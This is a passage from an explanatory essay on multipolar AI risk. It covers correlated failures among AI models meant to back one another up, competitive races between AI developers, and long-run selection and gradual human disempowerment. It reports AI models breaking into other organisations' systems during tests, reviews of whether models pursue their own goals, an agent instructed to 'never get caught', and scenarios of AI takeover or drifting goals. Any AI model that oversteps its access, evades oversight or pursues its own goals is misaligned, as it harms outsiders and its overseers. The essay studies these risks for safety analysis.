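The markets behaved as the formula predicts. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trading with one another, chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine copies added nothing measurable, and a market of forty did no better. Begin and colleagues caution that their questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, on which models trained on the same web pages are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

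The effective number describes how well a group estimates something, but for guards or backups the relevant quantity is the chance that they all fail. If two systems each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 5 per cent and ρ is 0.40, that chance is 2.15 per cent, nearly nine times the figure for independent systems. Once one system has failed, the other has a 43 per cent chance of failing too. When failures are rare, ρ and β are almost equal, so a correlation of 0.40 would be at least four times the highest value on the checklist for safety equipment. Nobody knows whether the correlation for rare, serious failures is close to the correlation for misconceptions.

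### Which differences matter

If some pairs of models fail together less often than others, it would help to know which pairs in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two ways of telling models apart. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

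Tieman and Markou used two measures, one of difference in meaning and one based on file compression. A compression program shortens text by finding patterns in it, so if two answers take up much less space compressed together than compressed separately, they follow similar patterns, whatever they are about. They also compressed the answers with their characters scrambled, which let them remove similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often.

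Difference in meaning did not predict shared failure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart. When pairs were compared by the compression measure instead, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar to 0.086 among the least similar, a drop of 48 per cent. After allowing for meaning and ability, the rank correlation between compression diversity and shared failure averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks.

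A correlation of that size is weak, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. But the measure needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can apply it to a closed model. It also means that two chatbots with different opinions and personalities may be no safer as a pair than two that sound alike.

### The baseline problem

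All of these results compare the agreement between models with the agreement expected by chance, which is hard to define. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline largely determines how much excess agreement a researcher finds. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study.

Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that each of two models gets 10 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 40 per cent of the questions overall. A researcher who knows only that figure expects both to be wrong on 16 per cent of the questions, but both are wrong on 25 per cent, even if the models have no connection, because their errors are concentrated on the hard questions.

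When Jo and colleagues added each question's difficulty to the baseline, much of the apparent excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

But the choice of models can hide a real similarity. Researchers usually have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models for comparison. They could not determine whether the Helm models are truly alike. For the Hugging Face data, they concluded that some excess similarity is real, because the models cluster more by maker and model family than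 by their strengths in particular subjects.

The baseline matters less to someone who depends on a backup. Knight and Leveson observed that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. If every AI misses a disguised cyberattack, the attack succeeds whether it was hard to spot or the AIs had copied one another. The cause matters when people try to fix the problem, because a differently trained model may help if the shared failures come from training, but not if the task is too hard for any of the models.

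### From wrong answers to dangerous goals

These studies measured mistakes about facts, forecasts and job applicants. None tested whether models that make the same mistakes also have the same goals. Models with quite different goals might make the same chemistry error, and similar training might give models the same bad goal even if they share few factual errors.

AIs with the same kind of goal wouldn't necessarily be allies. If each of several AIs wanted power for itself, they would share a fault but still be rivals.

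Testing is unlikely to show whether different AI systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions of software fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that two systems fail together less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a joint failure. For an AI takeover, each trial would have to give the systems what they took to be a real opportunity to take over. A low correlation between failures on ordinary tests is therefore only weak evidence of safety, and a high correlation is a reason not to assume independence where nobody can measure it.

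### Why models make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause of shared errors is shared training data. Spiro notes that all the major models learn from large parts of the public internet, and so from the same stories and assumptions. Some of their biases already existed in people. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters' errors across different kinds of event correlated with the models' errors at 0.87, although that figure is based on only five categories.

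Training methods are another cause of correlated errors. After a model's initial training, developers usually train it further to favour the kinds of answer that people or other judges prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this further training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one, while accuracy also improved. In this experiment, the training pushed copies of a single model towards one preferred answer. The experiment doesn't show that two companies' training would push their models towards the same answer, but this may well happen if the companies reward similar kinds of helpfulness.

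Developers also train new models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, which can pass on errors along with skills. Text written by models ends up on the web too, where it becomes training data for the next generation. Either process could make two models closely related without anyone having announced a link. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

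### Making redundancy real

Reducing what the systems share usually helps more than adding systems. In the example with three components, adding seven more leaves the chance of total failure at about 0.5 per cent. Keeping three components but cutting β from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers that chance to about 0.06 per cent.

The engineers' checklist suggests that AI systems meant to back one another up should run in separate data centres, preferably on different chips and supporting software. Different teams should train and maintain them, using different data and methods where possible, and should test them in different ways. Systems from two fiercely competing companies may still fail together if both companies rent computers from the same supplier.

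Variety also has to be deliberate. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways components could fail together and change the designs, rather than trusting separate teams to produce variety by chance. AI developers could choose the backup that fails least often together with the main system, even if another candidate scored higher alone. Simpler measures help a little. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy, but the ten were still worth only about two independent judges.

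A system can also stop when its components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. This arrangement doesn't need to determine which program is right, and it is dangerous only when both make the same mistake. It works because stopping a train is safe. An AI that runs a power grid or defends a country may have no safe way to stop, unless people keep another way of doing the job. Trained staff, simple programs with fixed limits and manual switches all fail sometimes, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with how a language model learned.

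One owner could do nearly all of this, but the same people would still control all the systems. A bad order, a coup or stolen passwords could then turn even very different AIs to one purpose, and only separate control removes that common cause of failure.

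## Competition between developers and its effect on safety

AI systems under separate control usually have separate owners, who compete if they want the same customers, investors and researchers. This competition can be a race to the top, in which each developer makes its AI safer because buyers, staff or governments reward the safest one, or a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because the others do. A company can be in both races at once. For example, it may spend heavily to stop its chatbot insulting customers while shortening its tests for rarer and larger dangers.

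### How rivals could make one another safer

Davidson and Hadshar, who examine whether Western AI projects should merge, point out that competition gives AI developers reasons to be careful. A developer can gain by exposing faults in its rivals' systems, or by publishing technical safety research that makes it look more responsible than they do. A safer product can win customers, if they want safety and can recognise it. Competition also widens access to advanced AI, because companies try to sell better products sooner and more cheaply.

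Each of these steps works only under certain conditions. Rivals can find faults only in systems they can test, and companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Customers can leave only if another supplier is about as good and switching is easy. Published research improves a company's reputation only if readers can tell careful work from advertising. Lower prices spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and the harm outweighs the benefit wherever a single misuse is enough to cause a disaster.

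For competition to improve safety, buyers must above all be able to observe it. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that a model "safer than its predecessor" is only one that scored better on tests somebody built. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals, but it will fail a user in crisis who needs directing to help. Customers who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one will choose by price and ability, and a developer that spent more on safety will have raised its costs without gaining a competitive advantage.

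For competition to improve safety, the harm must also fall on the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where it does. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the fine or its reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all the agencies and it can't recover the whole benefit in fees.

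Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the condition fails. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the AI's developer, and the buyer might be the person who wanted the pandemic. Smaller accidents can harm outsiders too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during badly configured tests.

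### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposing mechanism as a game in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI and the winner imposes the risk on everyone. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

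A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is less than 1, this always lets the team overtake a more capable team that takes full precautions, but if µ is 10 it rarely does.

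Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose that one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Against this, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it does win, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

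*s* = µ / (*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

Under this formula, a larger field is more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with more rivals the team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong. With µ = 1 and two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), each team chooses *s* = ½, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, *s* falls to ⅕ and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the two rivals halved their enmity, both would take full precautions and the risk would disappear.

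Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
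| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak gives up more safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain without losing. The winner chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the risk is 90 per cent.

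More teams can also make the race safer. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. The game also rules out a race to the top because it assumes that no customers reward the careful team, nobody punishes the careless one, and safety always slows a team down. In practice, however, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

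### Later models

The result that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome, and call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more. They find that the result holds only in highly decisive races. In other races, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, which outweighs the added danger from rivals who learn that they are close and cut corners. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in any case.

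A long lead isn't always safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Presumably a bitter enemy that is far behind sees a dangerous shortcut as its only chance. If the same holds for companies, one laboratory's long lead would reduce the risk only if the others could accept its success.

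The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, but real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

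Fear of disaster can restrain selfish firms, but only if the danger is large, because they consider only their own profits. In the simplest model, the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms do better by racing unless the yearly risk exceeds the extra yearly growth in profits that racing brings. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and 5 per cent at a safe pace, the firms would prefer to race at any yearly risk below about 5 per cent. A yearly risk of 5 per cent amounts to about a 40 per cent chance of disaster over ten years.

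Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, knowing about rivals' progress therefore helps, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it does harm. Today's market, with new models every few months, looks more like the game of repeated moves, though a final sprint to superintelligence might be closer to the one with a single choice.

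In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of doom when AGI arrives.

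Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. In the example, three laboratories start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing power that each can use for capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If they keep racing but each raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance is still 54 per cent.

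Gan separates two reasons why laboratories rush. Each wants to be first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The race to be first accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk, averaged across two methods of calculation. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. But if all laboratories published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real open-source releases, however, come late, leave much out and also help foreign rivals.

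These numbers depend heavily on their inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research. The model calculates how strong the incentive to win must be to explain that choice, so it can't show that laboratories race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, competition's share of the extra risk drops to 44 per cent.

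Experiments offer a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move paid more and took the player forward one and a half steps, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the limit from 60 to 90 per cent made no measurable difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. However, among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one.

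Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically clear in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, so the comparisons need repeating. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who took the risk. A laboratory can pass most of its risk on to other people, which should make it more tempting to take risks.

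### What laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

Developers now disclose far more about the dangers of their models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's own models would act against people's interests. Anthropic published it with a critique from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in an outside assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

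The joint assessment and the published safety frameworks are what a race to the top would look like, but rivalry may not be the main cause. METR organised the assessment, and California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a published framework no longer shows that a company chose to be open.

Promises to slow down have fared worse than disclosure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In version 3, the company dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports this change in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, citing a list by the critic Nathan Calvin. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that the new version separates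 what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like all developers to be required to do. He regards the new version as a plan, since the company can change it at any time.

Calvin's list also includes a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A team in *Racing to the Precipice* reasons the same way, except that Anthropic expects to use its lead for safety. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for a Californian safety law, its strict filters against biological misuse, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps cost Anthropic a lot. They show that a leading company can exercise some caution, though none of them meant letting a rival pass it.

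In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the advance of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh record that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. Critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. Developers caught in a race to the bottom would also ask for such intervention, because each would rather everyone slowed down than slow down alone. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and in his model it doesn't slow the race.

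METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn about a developer's safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, much less because of the company's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

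Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither, even though the review judged its work harshly. But the reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

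A second review looked more closely at how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Those findings could help competitors, so rivalry gives a company a reason to hide evidence that outsiders need to judge its safety.

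The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Speaking for himself, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

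David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the problem was the companies' culture and went deeper than particular rules. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

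Resignations are weak evidence about competition, because satisfied employees don't resign in protest and a company without rivals could also have a bad safety culture. Overall, the record of these two years suggests that the race to the top has been stronger in disclosure, which takes a company little time, and the race to the bottom has been stronger in decisions about speed.

### What 272 experts expect

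Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation was next at 3.47. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, were not among the five most severe.

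The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as before, the average estimate was 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and 18 per cent for power centralisation, a difference that was not statistically significant. With cost-effective countermeasures, these figures fell to 7 and 11 per cent, and all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more.

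The experts may therefore believe that a race is easier to control than a concentration of power, though Saeri and colleagues caution that a large fall doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce. When the experts each chose three top concerns, 23.5 per cent picked power centralisation, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The study can't be used to judge whether rivalry between laboratories is good or bad, because its definition of competitive dynamics includes races between states and covers only the harm that competition does.

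Its findings on who would be harmed are more relevant to whether competition disciplines developers. The experts judged AI users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers only moderately to highly vulnerable. Users can put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor, but people who have never used its product can't.

### When rivalry helps and when it harms

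Competition improves safety when the people harmed are customers who can see the fault, or trace the damage to it, and can switch to another product. Bad legal advice, invented facts and leaked company data mostly meet these conditions. The damage in these cases is also small enough that everyone else can learn from the first few accidents which product to avoid.

Competition harms safety when the first developer to finish gains far more than the second, precautions take time, and the damage would fall on everyone, as it would in an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. The first such disaster could be too destructive for customers to learn from it, and a developer's good record on everyday faults is weak evidence that it can prevent one.

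Rules can give developers more reason to prevent some harms to outsiders. Liability makes a developer pay for such harm, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so even a large fine is a weak deterrent against a disaster whose damage would far exceed the company's worth. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard leads firms to invest more, but a strict one cuts their profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Davidson and Hadshar think governments could probably regulate the worst of the racing between Western projects, though they admit that good regulation is hard in such a new field. A limit on the speed of development has to bind every leading laboratory, and each must be able to see what the others are building before they release it.

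An additional competitor can make ordinary products safer while making a catastrophe more likely. If five similar laboratories already serve the market, a sixth gives customers little new choice but adds another team that might cut corners to finish first.

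## Long-run selection among AI systems and the institutions that use them

Competition won't end when the laboratories have built powerful AI. Companies, armies and governments will use it to compete with one another, and some will grow while others shrink. Over many years this could leave the world to AI systems and institutions that do little for people, even if nobody intended it. The argument has five premises:

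1. AI systems differ from one another, and so do the firms and states that run on them.
2. Their traits persist, because people and AIs copy and adapt whatever has worked.
3. Some traits make a system or an institution grow faster.
4. Caring for human interests costs something, which slows growth.
5. Nobody stops the faster growers from taking a larger and larger share.

If all five hold, the part of the world's resources that serves human interests will dwindle.

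The first three premises are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI. Companies will give their AI agents different goals and limits. Developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments, so traits persist even when a model is trained from scratch. Users then adopt some systems more than others. This process doesn't require genes, as it didn't with web browsers. Microsoft once stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but they switched to better browsers anyway, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

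The fourth premise is more open to dispute. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one that tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent has more options, including all of the first one's, so it will tend to do better if it judges the risks well. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads a system at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, leaves more descendants without intending to.

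Selection can also work in people's favour. Breeders have produced gentle dogs, and customers who can recognise helpful AIs will help them spread. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps a system spread, but adds that merely seeming useful does too. He also expects AIs to take over the design of later AIs, eventually producing new generations within minutes, which would give people much less chance to do the selecting.

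### How a small difference grows

Suppose two groups of institutions each start with half the world's wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other grows by 8 per cent because it spends the difference on things people value, such as leisure, welfare and human control over decisions. After *t* years, the second group's wealth is (1.08/1.10)ᵗ times the first group's.

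| Years | Slower group's share of all wealth | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 29% | 47 times |
| 100 | 14% | 2,200 times |
| 200 | 2.5% | 4.8 million times |
| 300 | 0.4% | 10.6 billion times |

No economy could grow this fast for 300 years on one planet, but the shares depend almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates. If the groups grew at 3 and 1 per cent a year, the slower one would have about 12 per cent of the total after a century.

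The slower-growing group becomes enormously rich but loses nearly all of its share of the economy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual way of being outcompeted, in which the loser runs out of resources and dies. He considers a shrinking share a disaster too, because the faster-growing group uses up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who mainly want their descendants to live well might accept 0.4 per cent of a vast economy, provided they could keep it.

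Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call the decline in people's share of the economy relative disempowerment, and warn that the disempowerment could become absolute. If AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, the price of necessities could rise beyond what people can afford, even as the economy booms.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the general description of how selection changes a population. It can be written as

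Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where *z* is a trait, *w* is the factor by which its holder grows, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which depends on how closely the trait goes with growth. The second is change within each lineage, such as a company that adopts new values. In the example, let *z* be 1 for the group that spends on human values and 0 for the other. In the first year the selection term is −0.005/1.09, so the average falls from 50 per cent to about 49.5. The second term is zero because neither group changes. If people could win over slightly less than 1 per cent of the faster group each year, the two terms would cancel out and the share would stay at a half.

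People can therefore resist selection in two ways. They can pass laws that change which traits bring growth, and they can keep correcting the systems and institutions that drift away from what people want.

### Multipolar traps

Competition may also leave everyone worse off, including the winners. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes multipolar traps, in which participants competing for one thing can each get ahead by sacrificing something else. Once the others follow, nobody is ahead any more and the sacrificed thing is gone. In Alexander's reading, the poet Allen Ginsberg uses the ancient god Moloch to explain what keeps a system going if everybody in it hates it. Alexander uses the name for a process that nobody runs.

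*Notes From Moloch*, a selection of passages from the essay, sorts the traps into types. Some resemble the prisoner's dilemma, as when each fishing crew gains by catching more until the fish run out. Another type is the dollar auction, in which losing bidders also pay, so two people can each end up bidding more than a dollar for a dollar. Other traps are races to the bottom, including the Malthusian trap, in which a population grows until its members have barely enough to live on.

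In an AI version, a hundred companies might each spend 3 per cent of their revenue on people who check their AI's decisions. A company that stops checking saves the 3 per cent, but its errors cost every company, including itself, 0.1 per cent of revenue. It gains 2.9 per cent overall, so the others stop too. Each company then saves 3 per cent but loses 10 per cent to the combined errors. No company gains by resuming its checks alone, because it would spend 3 per cent to avoid a loss of 0.1 per cent.

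In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish such traps from a harder problem. All the companies in the example would prefer to go back to checking, so an agreement they could enforce would solve their problem. But the fast growers in the earlier example are getting what they want, so they have no reason to sign one. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that values growing and consuming resources for their own sake. It would enjoy an arms race that any other participant would want to escape.

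### What people could lose

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways in which a growing, increasingly complex civilisation could lose everything of value. Both involve uploads, human minds that run on computers. In the first, uploads start to buy mental skills from specialists, beginning with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Those that still do everything themselves fall behind. If the specialised modules that replace whole minds aren't conscious, the result is a rich society with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom later called this a "Disneyland with no children" in *Superintelligence*. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive labour, because play, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

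Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that past progress gives little reason for confidence. Average income has risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations, and human reproduction is slow. Uploads or AIs could copy themselves in moments and double their numbers within days. Even very fast economic growth could not keep up, so without limits on copying, incomes would fall towards subsistence.

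Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such an economy in detail. Most of its inhabitants are short-lived copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and they work too fast for ordinary humans to compete. Hanson views this world more favourably than Bostrom does. It would have a great many inhabitants, free of disease and well suited to their work, and he thinks most of them could have lives worth living. If the copies are conscious, that is a consolation for someone who judges a world by the welfare of everyone in it.

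This is less consoling for a world run by today's kind of AI. Hanson's workers start as copies of human brains, so they begin with human feelings and friendships, and competition would have to remove these. A language model learns from human writing, but nobody knows whether it feels anything.

Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be empty. Locusts would need to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so they would be highly intelligent, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful that they would feel joy or be kind to the weak, since such kindness rarely helps in competition. He suggests such a world might be like wild nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He still thinks unrestrained competition could turn out badly enough to justify some limits.

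### Losing influence without a takeover

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than people can. For a while they sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

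Critch argues that the process ends the same way even when the details vary. In one version software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. On this view, making one company's AI safe would not change the outcome.

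One weak point in the story is that an AI that really served its company's owners would warn them about the danger and keep enough food and air for them. One answer is that the owners might tell it to stop consulting them because meetings slow the company down. Every board might wish that all the boards would slow down, but none would do so alone. This multipolar trap explains how owners could lose control of what their companies do better than it explains why AIs that still wanted to serve them would let them starve. The ending probably requires the AIs' goals to have drifted as well.

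Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to states and culture. People influence institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to prosper. Wages had made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century when they wrote. If AI does the work, then even if no AI seeks power, institutions will need people less, and people will have less money and leverage to protect their direct influence.

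The best evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that their governments can depend less on citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Unlike a fully automated state, though, Norway still needs human police officers, judges and soldiers.

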